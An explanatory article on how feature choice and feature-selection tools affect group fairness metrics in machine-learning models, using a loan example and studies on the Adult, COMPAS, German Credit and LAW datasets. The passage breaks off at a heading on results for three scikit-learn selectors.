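# How the choice of features changes the fairness of machine-learning models, and how to test it

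## What are features, sensitive attributes and group fairness metrics?

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how automated decisions affect different groups of people, such as whom a lender's model approves and whom it wrongly turns down. A model's features are the inputs its builders give it, and they are the only information it has about a person. Adding or dropping features can shift approvals and errors from one group to another, and researchers disagree about which way they usually shift. Papers use the field's basic terms inconsistently, so this section defines them using a single loan model.

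### A loan model, from table to decision

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) is a bank's table of past loans, with 1,000 rows, one per borrower, and 21 columns. Twenty columns describe the loan and the borrower. They include the loan's amount and its duration in months, the borrower's savings, age, housing and time with the current employer, and whether there was a telephone landline in the borrower's name. The last column records whether the borrower kept to the credit contract.

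Each of the twenty descriptive columns can serve as a feature, an input variable that a model uses to make a prediction. A model's feature set is all the features it receives. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) call the raw inputs "variables" and reserve "features" for inputs constructed from them, though they use the terms interchangeably where the distinction doesn't matter. The last column is the label, the recorded outcome the model has to predict. Fairness researchers treat one value of the label as favourable to the person, here "repaid", because a prediction of repayment gets the applicant a loan.

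The bank's data scientists split the rows into training data and test data. A learning algorithm fits the model to the training data by finding patterns that connect features with labels. The data scientists then run the model on the test data, which the algorithm has not processed, and compare its predictions with the labels. They use separate rows because a good score on the training data may only reflect memorisation. A new applicant has no label yet, so the model estimates the probability of repayment from the applicant's features, and the bank approves everyone above some cut-off.

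If labels are recorded wrongly more often for one group than for another, the data have label bias, which testing against those same labels cannot reveal. Loan tables also contain outcomes only for people who got a loan. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) points this out for the German data, where the bank had already judged every borrower creditworthy. A model trained on that table has no examples of people the bank turned down.

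### The sensitive attribute as input and as yardstick

A sensitive attribute, which some papers call a "protected attribute", is a characteristic such as sex, race or age by which people judge fairness. It divides the population into a privileged group, which tends to receive the favourable outcome more often, and an unprivileged group. Researchers choose how to divide the population, and the division is often crude. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined how publications handled race in COMPAS, a widely used dataset of criminal defendants with six race categories. Of the 59 publications that gave enough detail, 53 reduced the six categories to two, and only one kept the full data.

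A bank can use a sensitive attribute such as sex in two ways. It can include sex in the feature set as an input column, so that two applicants who differ only in sex may get different predictions. Or it can leave sex out of the feature set and use it only to test the model. In that case, an auditor groups the test rows by sex after the model has made its predictions and compares the results. A bank can also do both, but if it never collected the attribute, it cannot make this comparison directly.

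Fairness through unawareness means leaving the sensitive attribute out of the feature set and calling the model fair for that reason. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Fairness Testing* that this ignores correlations between the sensitive attribute and the rest of the data. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about the sensitive attribute. The usual example is the postcode, and Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, cite earlier work in which zip codes stood in for race. Marital status can be a more direct proxy. Its values nearly reveal the sensitive attribute in Adult, a US census dataset, so the experiments in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) left it out there but kept it in a Taiwanese credit-card dataset.

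Proxy strength can be measured by training a second model to predict the sensitive attribute from the remaining columns and scoring its accuracy. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) computed this score and many other properties for a large collection of datasets. On average, this score was the most informative property for predicting how much seven fairness interventions would change the gap in error rates between groups.

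### How features get chosen

Feature selection means choosing, by hand or by algorithm, which of the available features the model receives. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Selection*, describe three families of algorithms:

- Filter methods rank the features by some property of the data, such as correlation with the label, and discard the low-ranking ones without training the final model at all.
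- Wrapper methods train a model on one candidate subset after another and keep the subset that performs best.
- Embedded methods select during training itself, most commonly through a penalty that pushes the weights of less useful features to exactly zero.

Wrappers require a lot of computation. With *d* features there are 2^*d* possible subsets, or more than a million for the twenty columns of the German table, so in practice a wrapper searches only some of them. In their standard form, all three families select features for predictive performance and don't treat the sensitive attribute specially.

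### Three metrics, computed once

Suppose the test data contain 200 past borrowers, 100 from each group. The bank knows which of them repaid, and "approved" means that the model would have approved the borrower.

| | Privileged group | Unprivileged group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Repaid | 60 | 40 |
| Repaid, and the model approves | 54 | 30 |
| Did not repay, but the model approves | 8 | 6 |
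| Approval rate | 62/100 = 0.62 | 36/100 = 0.36 |
| True positive rate (approvals among repayers) | 54/60 = 0.90 | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| False positive rate (approvals among non-repayers) | 8/40 = 0.20 | 6/60 = 0.10 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose recorded outcome is favourable. Here the base rate is 0.60 for the privileged group and 0.40 for the unprivileged group. The gap is −0.20, following the convention in *Fair Preprocessing* (Biswas and Rajan, 2021) of subtracting the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's. In that paper's formulas, *Y* is the label and *Ŷ* is the prediction, with 1 as the favourable value. *A* is the sensitive attribute, which is 1 for the privileged group and 0 for the unprivileged group.

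Statistical parity difference (SPD) compares approval rates:

$$\text{SPD} = P[\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0] - P[\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1] = 0.36 - 0.62 = -0.26$$

Equal opportunity difference (EOD) compares true positive rates, so it concerns only people who did repay:

$$\text{EOD} = P[\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=0] - P[\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=1] = 0.75 - 0.90 = -0.15$$

Average odds difference (AOD) takes the mean of the true positive gap and the false positive gap:

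$$\text{AOD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.75 - 0.90) + (0.10 - 0.20)\big] = -0.125$$

Zero means parity, and a negative value means that the privileged group does better on that metric.

A large part of the −0.26 SPD could exist even if the model made no errors. A model that predicted every one of these outcomes correctly would approve 60 people in the privileged group and 40 in the unprivileged group, for an SPD of −0.20, while its EOD and AOD would both be zero. One way to split the gap is to apply the privileged group's true and false positive rates to the unprivileged group, which gives 0.90 × 40 + 0.20 × 60 = 48 approvals. The drop from 62 to 48 then comes from the different base rates, and the drop from 48 to 36 comes from the model's different error rates. We can't tell from this calculation whether the base-rate part is a fact about borrowers or a product of past discrimination and label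 bias.

Improving one metric can also worsen another. To bring SPD to zero without changing its decisions for the privileged group, the bank would have to approve 62 people in the unprivileged group, which has only 40 repayers. At least 22 of those approved would be non-repayers, raising the group's false positive rate from 0.10 to at least 0.37, compared with 0.20 for the privileged group.

AOD averages signed numbers, so a true positive gap of −0.10 and a false positive gap of +0.10 cancel to zero, making the model look perfectly fair. Le Quy and colleagues avoid this by adding the absolute gaps. Their measure ranges from 0 to 2 and is 0.25 for this model. AOD also counts a mistaken approval as a benefit to the applicant, which is debatable for someone who goes on to default.

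Papers differ in the signs and abbreviations they use, which can cause mistakes. Le Quy and colleagues subtract in the opposite order for statistical parity, so their value here would be +0.26. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses "EOD" for equalized odds, the requirement that both true and false positive rates match, and "EOP" for equal opportunity. It also reports absolute gaps, which show the size of a disparity but not which group it favours. A model that overcorrects and starts to disadvantage the other group can therefore look the same as one that never improved.

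Estimates of these metrics are imprecise when groups are small. The EOD of −0.15 above uses 60 repayers in one group and 40 in the other, so its standard error is about 0.08 and its 95% confidence interval just reaches zero.

These metrics are averages over groups, so they don't measure whether the model treated a particular applicant fairly. This model would have refused ten people in the unprivileged group who repaid their loans, and EOD doesn't show which ten or why. If the model swapped one of them for an approved repayer in the same group, none of the three metrics would change. A better score also doesn't have to mean that anyone is better off. If the model approved 45 of the privileged group's repayers instead of 54, EOD would be exactly zero, but the model would refuse nine more creditworthy people and nobody in the unprivileged group would gain a loan. Definitions of individual fairness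 try to assess how each applicant is treated, typically by requiring that similar people get similar outcomes, but someone has to decide what counts as similar, and Chen and colleagues note that this choice can change the result.

### The datasets behind most of the experiments

Researchers rarely get access to a bank's real loan data, so they test their ideas on a few public datasets. In a survey of 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021, Fabris and colleagues counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS, 35 of German Credit and 19 of Bank Marketing. All four are still in use, for example in *FairRF* (2026), a study of methods for making software fairer.

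| Dataset | What the model predicts | Data from | Main known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether a US survey respondent earns over $50,000 | 1994 | The income cut-off is arbitrary and distorts group results |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, reoffends within two years | 2013–2014 | The label records re-arrest, not re-offence |
| German Credit | Whether a borrower repays as agreed | 1973–1975 | Nobody can recover the borrower's sex from it |
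| Bank Marketing | Whether a Portuguese bank's client takes a term deposit after a sales call | 2008–2010 | Researchers prepare it in incompatible ways |

Adult's income cut-off of $50,000 affects how fair a model appears. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the data back to the original census survey and found that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. The large majority of Black and female rows are therefore labelled "no", and a model can do well on them by predicting "no" almost every time. A plain logistic regression was 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate on women, whereas the usual worry is that models work worse for disadvantaged groups. When Ding and colleagues moved the cut-off between $6,000 and $70,000, the size of the fairness violations changed substantially.

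The COMPAS label is based on arrests, which depend on which areas and people the police patrol, so a model with equal true positive rates on this dataset may be far from equal with respect to actual offending. The dataset also contains a processing error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, showed that the journalists who compiled the two-year file kept 998 repeat offenders whom their own time limit should have excluded, which raised the recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates of the COMPAS risk score itself, which is reassuring for EOD and AOD but less so for any measure that depends on base rates.

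In the German Credit dataset, marital status and sex share a column, and one code covers both single men and women who are not single. Even so, 10 of the 22 publications that Simson and colleagues examined in 2024 reported extracting sex from the data. Fairness results by sex on this dataset are noisy at best. Age has its own column and doesn't have this problem. The base rate is also artificial, because the sample has a much higher share of bad loans than the bank's real business had.

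The main problem with the Bank Marketing dataset is that researchers use it inconsistently. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* page offers four versions of the file, and a 2024 study by Simson and colleagues found that nine articles had prepared the data in seven different ways, varying the version, the sensitive attribute and the age cutoff for "young". They then ranked 13 models under each set-up. Rankings by predictive performance agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the average for fairness rankings was 0.04, so the fairest model in one article's version of the data could be among the least fair in another's. Recent papers still differ, with *FairRF* splitting clients at age 25 and *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) using marital status. The dataset also includes the length of the sales call, which a realistic model could not use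 because it is unknown until the call ends.

Better datasets are available for testing fairness. Ding and colleagues built five new prediction tasks from US census data covering every state from 2014 to 2018, and found that the effect of the same fairness intervention varied greatly from state to state. *Bias Begins with Data* provides 44 datasets and standard code for preparing them.

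## Does a larger feature set make a model fairer?

The two main studies of whether more features make a model fairer reached opposite conclusions, and both are plausible. A model with only a few features may have little to separate two loan applicants except their group. More features should then make it fairer, because it can tell reliable borrowers from unreliable ones within each group. But any extra feature may also be a proxy that carries the group differences in the data into the model's decisions, which would make the model less fair.

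### Zhang and Harman's result and its reversal

In *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, Zhang and Harman (2021) varied the numbers of features and training rows and measured the effect on fairness and accuracy. They report that models with larger feature sets were both fairer and more accurate, contrary to the common belief that improving one usually reduces the other. Larger training sets did not make models fairer, and could make them less fair when the feature set was insufficient.

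The study's best-known result is that larger feature sets improved fairness by 38% on average. The conference abstract calls this an "average increase rate" in fairness, another version has "average effect rate", and neither defines the term. It is probably a relative change in the fairness metrics. *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing* (Shome, Cruz and van Deursen, 2024) uses a rescaling from earlier work, including Zhang and Harman's, that puts every metric between 0 and 1, with higher values for more bias. On such a scale, a 38% improvement would take the loan model's SPD from −0.26 to about −0.16. It wouldn't mean that 38% fewer people got a wrong decision. An average can also include cases where fairness fell.

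Meng and colleagues investigated the same question in *Less Is More* (online 2025, print 2026), but excluded sensitive attributes from the inputs. Performance again rose with the number of features, but this time fairness fell. The exclusion of sensitive attributes is the most obvious possible explanation for the different fairness result. The paper also proposes a method for ranking features, called HEFR.

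### Follow-up experiments

Shome and colleagues modelled their experiment on Zhang and Harman's. They used four kinds of classifier on German Credit, COMPAS, Adult, Bank Marketing and a survey of medical expenditure. Each run started with three features plus the sensitive attribute and added the remaining features one at a time. They repeated this 50 times, each time with the features in a new random order. They remark in passing that more features "usually enhance model fairness", but give no effect size, because they were studying whether group gaps in the training labels predict gaps in the model's decisions. Random ordering is a sensible way to study the number of features, since no single feature always comes first, but averaging over the orders removes any information about which features matter.

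Langenberg, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Group Fairness and Accuracy in Automated Decision Making*, tested how adding features affects fairness and accuracy. They trained logistic regressions on two datasets and always included race as an input. On COMPAS, fairness and accuracy both improved as the feature set grew. The other dataset, LAW, covers more than 20,000 US law students surveyed in 1991, and the model predicts whether a student will pass the bar exam. There, adding features reduced fairness and hardly changed accuracy.

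Langenberg and colleagues then changed the order in which they added the features. In the original COMPAS sequence, the number of prior offences came seventh out of eight, and adding it produced most of the improvement in fairness. When they moved it up to second place, right after race, adding the other features brought no further gain. On LAW, the original sequence began with test scores and grades, and the loss of fairness levelled off after the seventh feature. The new sequence began with family income, part-time study and the tier of the law school, and fairness fell when they added a combined score from the admission test and undergraduate grades. They concluded that fairness depends on the information in particular features rather than on the size of the set.

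The later experiments line up like this:

| Experiment | Sensitive attribute among the inputs? | Fairness as features were added | Accuracy or performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shome and colleagues, five datasets | Yes | Usually rose | No result given by number of features |
| Langenberg and colleagues, COMPAS | Yes | Rose, mostly with one feature | Rose |
| Langenberg and colleagues, LAW | Yes | Fell | Hardly changed |
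| Meng and colleagues | No | Fell | Rose |

The LAW result shows that keeping the sensitive attribute in the inputs doesn't guarantee that adding features will make a model fairer. Two datasets, two orderings and one kind of model give little basis for generalising further.

### One feature, two opposite effects

A small calculation shows how the sensitive attribute could reverse the result. Suppose the bank in the loan example knows only each of the 200 past borrowers' group and whether their savings are high or low.

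| | Privileged group | Unprivileged group |
|---|---|---|
| High savings | 70 people, 50 repaid | 30 people, 20 repaid |
| Low savings | 30 people, 10 repaid | 70 people, 20 repaid |

The bank approves anyone whose estimated probability of repayment is above one half. It can build four models from this information:

| Inputs | Whom the model approves | Accuracy | SPD | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
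| None | Nobody | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings | Everyone with high savings | 0.70 | −0.40 | −0.33 |
| Group | The whole privileged group and nobody else | 0.60 | −1 | −1 |
| Group and savings | Everyone with high savings | 0.70 | −0.40 | −0.33 |

The two models that use savings approve the same 100 people. But a researcher who starts with the group as an input and then adds savings will see SPD improve from −1 to −0.40, while one who leaves the group out will see it worsen from 0 to −0.40. Both will see accuracy rise. Because their starting models differ, they could publish opposite findings about whether adding savings makes a model fairer, even though their final models make the same decisions about the same borrowers.

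The model with no inputs scores perfectly on both metrics because it rejects everyone, and any model that gives everyone the same answer will also score perfectly. A very small feature set without the sensitive attribute therefore scores well as a baseline, and adding almost any useful feature will seem to make the model less fair. If the small set includes the sensitive attribute, it can score very badly, and then almost any useful feature will seem to make the model fairer. If Zhang and Harman's 38% is a relative change, its size also depends on how unfair the smallest models were.

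Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a more general account. They study the model's score, meaning its estimated probability, before anyone applies a cut-off. They assume that the score is calibrated overall, so that 70% of all the people with a score of 0.7 do repay. They then measure two kinds of unfairness:

- Miscalibration within groups is the difference between the groups' repayment rates at the same score. If it is large, a score of 0.7 means different things for the two groups.
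- Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. It is closely related to EOD and AOD, but uses scores instead of approvals.

Each is a weighted sum that gives more weight to scores or outcomes where there are many people and both groups are well represented. With *A* = 1 for the privileged group and *Y* = 1 for repayment, the two must add up to a fixed total:

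$$\text{imbalance} + \text{miscalibration} = \text{MSE} \times \big(P[A=1 \mid Y=1] - P[A=1 \mid Y=0]\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0). The bracket depends only on the borrowers. In the example, the privileged group makes up 60% of repayers and 40% of non-repayers, so the bracket is 0.20. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. A model with a lower MSE has a smaller budget, but the budget reaches zero only if the model is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

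For the four loan models, the formula gives:

| Inputs | MSE | Total budget | Imbalance | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Savings | 0.210 | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Group | 0.240 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 |
| Group and savings | 0.210 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0 |

If a model has the group as an input and uses it well enough to be calibrated within each group, miscalibration is zero and imbalance makes up the whole budget. Any feature that lowers the error must then lower the imbalance, which fits Zhang and Harman's finding that accuracy and fairness rise together. If the group isn't an input, a useful feature still shrinks the budget, here from 0.050 to 0.042, but it also shifts most of the remainder from miscalibration to imbalance. EOD and AOD don't measure miscalibration within groups, so an experimenter who reports only those metrics will record a loss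 of fairness.

Elzayn and Goldin also tested this on benchmark data, adding features one by one but leaving out the sensitive one. Total unfairness fell fairly steadily, while its composition and even the signs of its parts changed. This is compatible with Meng and colleagues' result, but because the parts are signed, a disadvantage in one place can cancel an advantage elsewhere in the total. Elzayn and Goldin explicitly do not claim that such offsets are ethically acceptable. The total also leaves out SPD, which many people care about most.

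### Why fairness fell on the law-school data

The LAW experiment seems to contradict this account, since fairness fell even though race was an input. The cut-off probably explains the discrepancy. In the loan example, the groups' base rates of 0.60 and 0.40 lie on either side of the cut-off of one half, so a model given only the group would approve everyone in one group and no one in the other. In LAW, most students in both groups passed the bar exam, so a model given only race would predict a pass for everyone and look perfectly fair.

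The full LAW model came close to doing this. Its accuracy was 0.952, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on students who passed and on students who failed, was only 0.566. Together these figures imply that it identified fewer than one in five of the students who failed. Its SPD was a modest −0.061. When Langenberg and colleagues tuned the model for balanced accuracy instead, balanced accuracy rose to 0.813 and SPD went to −0.410. The first model's gap was therefore small largely because it rarely predicted that anyone would fail. The tuned model used test scores and grades to predict failure more often, and it did so disproportionately for non-white students.

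COMPAS is more like the loan example. More than half of the Black defendants had a re-arrest on record, but fewer than half of all defendants did, so race alone can put the groups on opposite sides of the cut-off. Adding the number of prior offences lets the model distinguish between people within each group.

Langenberg and colleagues suggest a different explanation for LAW, that the scores and grades are themselves biased because teachers' assessments may discriminate. That may be true of the grades, but it is harder to argue for the admission test, which teachers don't mark. The experiment also can't distinguish biased grades from accurate grades that differ between groups, because in both cases the model would start to predict failures and the gap would open.

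Follow-up experiments have directly tested only one explanation in this dispute, that particular features matter more than their number, and the reordering supports it. The arithmetic shows that including or excluding the sensitive attribute can reverse the result, but it is still conjecture that this happened in the published studies. A proper test would run the same sequence of feature sets twice on the same data, once with the sensitive attribute and once without, and change nothing else. Shome et al. and Langenberg et al. ran only the version that included it.

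Other differences between studies, such as data preparation, could also contribute. On Bank Marketing, changing the data preparation was enough to change the order of the fairness rankings. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) takes a promising approach by treating a claim such as "dropping the sensitive feature increases fairness" as a property to check across datasets, feature sets and model settings.

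### Why more training data doesn't make up for missing features

Zhang and Harman's finding about training data has received less attention than their finding about features, but it has stronger theoretical support. In *Why is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag split a model's error into three parts and ask how much each contributes to the gap between groups. Variance is the error from training on one random sample of people rather than another. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error of a model too simple to fit the real pattern. Noise is the error that remains when people with identical features have different outcomes. Unlimited training data would remove the variance but not the bias or the noise, and reducing the noise requires adding features.

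In the loan example, 30 of the 100 borrowers with high savings didn't repay. A bank with a million rows of data could estimate this default rate more precisely, but it still couldn't tell which of the applicants with high savings would default. It would need another feature, such as their income or their record on earlier loans.

This explains why extra rows may not help, but not why they could do harm. Zhang and Harman's explanation, as summarised by Langenberg and colleagues, is that the extra rows contain the same biases as the old ones, so the model learns to reproduce those biases more accurately.

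The group-only loan model is an extreme example. Suppose the bank estimates each group's repayment rate from ten past borrowers per group. Samples this small are often misleading, so the model will sometimes approve the unprivileged group or reject the privileged one, and across many such samples SPD averages about −0.47. With 100 borrowers per group, the model's estimates of the two rates almost always fall on the correct sides of one half, and the average SPD is about −0.96. The model can distinguish applicants only by group, and the larger sample makes it better at doing so. If the model also used applicants' savings, the extra data would help it learn about savings too, so it makes sense that the harm appears when the feature set is insufficient.

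The re-test of this finding was inconclusive. Langenberg and colleagues trained on between 10% and 90% of the rows and averaged over ten random splits. More rows slightly reduced fairness on COMPAS and had no significant effect on LAW. Accuracy didn't improve on either dataset, which suggests that these simple models had already learned most of what they could from the smallest samples. The largest training set also left only a tenth of the rows for testing, and fairness metrics are noisy on small test sets.

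Shome and colleagues interpret their results more optimistically. They found that with more training data, the gap in the model's decisions was less correlated with the gap in the training labels, and they suggest that models learn to make fairer predictions despite biased data. There is reason to doubt this, because the correlation is across 50 random draws from the same dataset. Large draws overlap heavily, so their label gaps barely differ, and the correlation would weaken even if the models' decisions were no fairer.

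### What a lender can infer

A bank can't safely assume that adding features will make its model fairer, or that removing them will. If it leaves sex out of its model and buys another useful feature, it should expect better accuracy and be prepared for wider gaps in approval rates and error rates. Zhang and Harman's average doesn't rule out wider gaps. But the gaps may not keep widening as the bank adds features. A perfect model has an EOD and AOD of zero, so a good enough feature may reverse some of the widening that weaker ones caused. COMPAS models are far from perfect, with an accuracy of 0.675 in Langenberg and colleagues' baseline.

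If the bank uses sex as an input, a new feature is more likely to narrow the gaps, but an improvement over a crude model is weak evidence of fairness. It is more useful to compare the model with one that uses the same features except sex. In the loan example, both models would make the same decisions, because once the bank knows an applicant's savings, also knowing their group changes nothing.

Either way, the bank should check how many people each model approves before interpreting its fairness score. A model that approves nearly everyone, or nearly no one, will have small gaps between groups whatever its features are. If the recorded labels are biased, a richer feature set can help the model reproduce that bias while both its accuracy and its EOD improve.

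There are also other ways to make a model fairer, and they may take less effort than adding features. Langenberg and colleagues' baseline COMPAS model had an SPD of −0.261. Lowering its cut-off from 0.50 to 0.42 changed the SPD to −0.180 and reduced accuracy from 0.675 to 0.653. Reweighing, which weights each training row by its group and label, changed the SPD to +0.043, slightly in favour of the unprivileged group, with an accuracy of 0.655. Neither method required new information about the defendants.

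## What do standard feature-selection tools do to fairness?

In the experiments described so far, researchers either fixed the order in which a model received its features or chose it at random. In practice, programmers often let a software tool choose the features. The tool keeps those that best predict the label, without considering how errors differ between groups. Two studies have measured how such tools affect fairness. Both found that selecting features often widens the gap between groups, but the effect depends on the tool, the dataset and the classifier. Some of the largest reported effects come from models that had almost stopped making favourable predictions.

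### How three common tools choose features

Both studies tested feature selectors from scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library for Python. The three relevant here are filter methods that score each feature separately against the label, as scikit-learn's *1.13. Feature selection* explains. The default score is the ANOVA F-value. For loan data, it compares the difference between a feature's average for repayers and its average for non-repayers with the spread of values within each set. A feature with a high F-value separates repayers from non-repayers well.

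The tools differ in where they draw the line:

- *SelectKBest* keeps the *k* highest-scoring features, with *k* = 10 unless the programmer changes it.
- *SelectPercentile* keeps a percentage of the features, by default the top 10%.
- *SelectFpr* keeps every feature that passes a significance test, by default those with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability that a feature unrelated to the label would score at least this high by chance.

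The name SelectFpr is confusing in work on fairness. "Fpr" stands for false positive rate, but the false positives here are useless features that pass the test by luck. If a bank tested 20 features unrelated to repayment, about one would pass. The tool can't use the classifier's false positive rate because it runs before there is a classifier.

The 200 borrowers from the earlier example show how the tools can disagree. Suppose the bank considers their savings, their group and whether they have a telephone landline, and that half of them have one. For features with two values, the F-value depends only on the number of rows *n* and the feature's correlation *r* with the label:

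$$F = \frac{r^2\,(n-2)}{1-r^2}$$

| Feature | Repayment rates | *r* | F-value | p-value | SelectKBest, *k* = 2 | SelectPercentile, 10% | SelectFpr, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.70 (high), 0.30 (low) | 0.4 | 37.7 | below 0.001 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Group | 0.60 (privileged), 0.40 (unprivileged) | 0.2 | 8.3 | 0.005 | keeps | drops | keeps |
| Landline | 0.55 (yes), 0.45 (no) | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.16 | drops | drops | drops |

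Two of the three tools keep the sensitive attribute because the privileged group repays more often. But a model that uses savings makes the same decisions with or without that attribute, and a tool that scores features one at a time can't detect that the attribute is redundant.

SelectFpr also accepts weaker correlations as the dataset grows. With 2,000 borrowers and the same repayment rates, the landline's F-value would be about 20, and the feature would pass easily. In a dataset as large as Adult (48,842 rows), a correlation of about 0.009 is enough to pass. SelectFpr may therefore keep nearly every feature of a large dataset, while SelectPercentile at its default setting discards about nine in ten, regardless of how useful they are.

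### Removing one stage from a pipeline

A machine-learning pipeline is a series of steps that ends with a classifier. The earlier steps, called preprocessing stages, might fill in missing values, rescale numbers or select features. Most fairness research had looked only at the classifier, so Biswas and Rajan (2021) set out to measure how each preprocessing stage affects fairness. They collected 37 pipelines for five datasets, with 69 preprocessing stages in total.

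Their method is to remove one stage, keep everything else the same, retrain the model and compare the two sets of predictions for the same people. Removing a feature selector gives the classifier all the features. They then count how many predictions changed in each group, and in which direction.

They built versions of this measure from several group fairness metrics. Let *Ŷ* be the prediction of the full pipeline and *Ŷ\** the prediction without the stage. In the notation used earlier, the SPD version amounts to:

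$$\big(P[\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0] - P[\hat{Y}^{*}=1 \mid A=0]\big) - \big(P[\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1] - P[\hat{Y}^{*}=1 \mid A=1]\big)$$

The first bracket is the change the stage makes to the unprivileged group's approval rate, and the second is the change it makes to the privileged group's. The result equals the pipeline's SPD with the stage minus its SPD without it. A positive value means the stage shifted approvals towards the unprivileged group, relative to the privileged one.

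In one German Credit pipeline, SelectKBest changed the prediction from good credit to bad for 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men. The fairness measure is the change in women's rate of good-credit predictions minus the change in men's. If no predictions changed the other way, it equals −0.011 − (−0.036) = +0.025. The positive value counts as favouring women, although SelectKBest improved no woman's prediction and made some worse. The measure also doesn't show whether the pipeline became fairer. The same change would narrow the gap if the pipeline's statistical parity difference was −0.10 without SelectKBest, moving it to −0.075, but widen the gap if it was already +0.05, moving it to +0.075.

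These percentages may represent very few people. Researchers usually count about 31% of the 1,000 borrowers as women. In a single test set of 300 people, 1.1% of the women would be one woman, and the standard error of the +0.025 would be about 0.017, so the result could easily be chance. Some of the people counted as women are probably single men, because the dataset uses the same code for both.

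The measure also misses changes that cancel out. If a stage causes five women to be refused loans and five others to be approved, the first bracket is zero even though ten women's outcomes changed. Counting the changes in each direction separately, as in the German Credit case, is more informative than the net figure.

### What selected and newly built features did

Biswas and Rajan found that selecting a subset of the features often made the models in their pipelines less fair. This agrees with Zhang and Harman's finding that larger feature sets were fairer. The effect depended on the selector. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* summarises Biswas and Rajan's results as showing that SelectKBest and SelectPercentile increased unfairness, while SelectFpr had no effect.

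SelectFpr may have removed very few features. A selector that keeps every feature leaves the model as it was, so it can't affect fairness. The number of features each tool dropped would show whether SelectFpr chose better features or just kept more of them.

Programmers also build new features out of existing columns, and Biswas and Rajan found that this can have a large effect on fairness. Their example comes from the Titanic dataset, a list of the ship's passengers used to predict who survived. Raw names are of little use to a classifier, so programmers extract each passenger's title, such as "Mr" or "Mrs", as a feature. The title nearly always reveals the passenger's sex, so deleting the sex column but keeping the title would remove almost no information about sex. A check for proxies among the original columns might miss this, because the name column looks like a meaningless identifier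 until someone extracts the title.

Biswas and Rajan changed only one stage at a time, so they could attribute a change in predictions to that stage with some confidence. But each result applies only to the pipeline they tested. The same selector could have a different effect with another classifier, or after a stage that had already changed the features. Biswas and Rajan used this dependence to choose later stages that offset the unfairness of earlier ones.

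### Building "neighbouring" datasets

A finding from one dataset may not hold for another that differs only slightly, such as next year's applicants to the same bank. Verya Monjezi and colleagues tested for this in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*. They call a practice robust if its effect on fairness stays consistent across datasets that closely resemble the original. They generated these "neighbouring" datasets with causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second.

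Their procedure has five steps:

1. An algorithm infers a causal graph from the original data. The data usually can't settle the direction of every arrow, so several graphs fit equally well. For Adult, one algorithm left two arrows undecided, which allows up to four graphs.
2. The researchers fit a formula to each variable in a graph, predicting it from the variables that point to it. They make 1,000 versions of each graph, with slightly different strengths for the arrows.
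3. They generate artificial people from these formulas and reject any who are too unlike the people in the original data.
4. They apply the practice they are testing, such as dropping sex, and measure how much it changes the model's EOD and accuracy.
5. They search for two neighbouring datasets on which the practice has contradictory effects. If they find such a pair, the practice is not robust.

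They applied this to six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, Bank Marketing, and data on law students, school students and heart patients. Their classifiers were logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. SelectKBest kept at least half of the features, and the other two selectors ran at their default settings. At 10%, SelectPercentile would keep only one of the ten features in their version of Adult.

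The check in the third step filtered out unrealistic data. On the Adult data, it accepted 95% of the real rows that the researchers had set aside, about half of the rows generated from the causal graphs, and almost none of those generated with random arrow strengths. On the heart data, which cover only 297 patients, fewer than one in five generated rows passed.

Monjezi and colleagues report EOD as an absolute value, so an increase always means a wider gap, whichever group it favours. Their printed formula for the true positive rate divides by everyone in the group instead of only those whose recorded outcome was favourable. For the loan model in the first section, that would give a gap of 0.24 instead of 0.15. The formula is probably a misprint, but if their code used it, their EOD figures would also reflect differences in base rates.

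### Dropping features at random

In their first demonstration, Monjezi and colleagues compared two of the possible graphs for Adult. One has an arrow from gender to occupation, and the other reverses that arrow, which they interpret as occupation shaping how society perceives gender. They generated data from each graph and trained logistic regressions, leaving out different sets of up to three non-sensitive features.

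With data from the first graph, dropping features mostly widened the gap. Dropping weekly working hours and marital status together raised EOD by 0.15, but dropping education, relationship and age lowered it by up to 0.13. With data from the second graph, EOD fell in every case, by up to 0.13.

Sex remained an input, so the first result is expected from the arithmetic in the previous section. The second result contradicts that expectation, as the law-school results did.

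### Results for the three selectors

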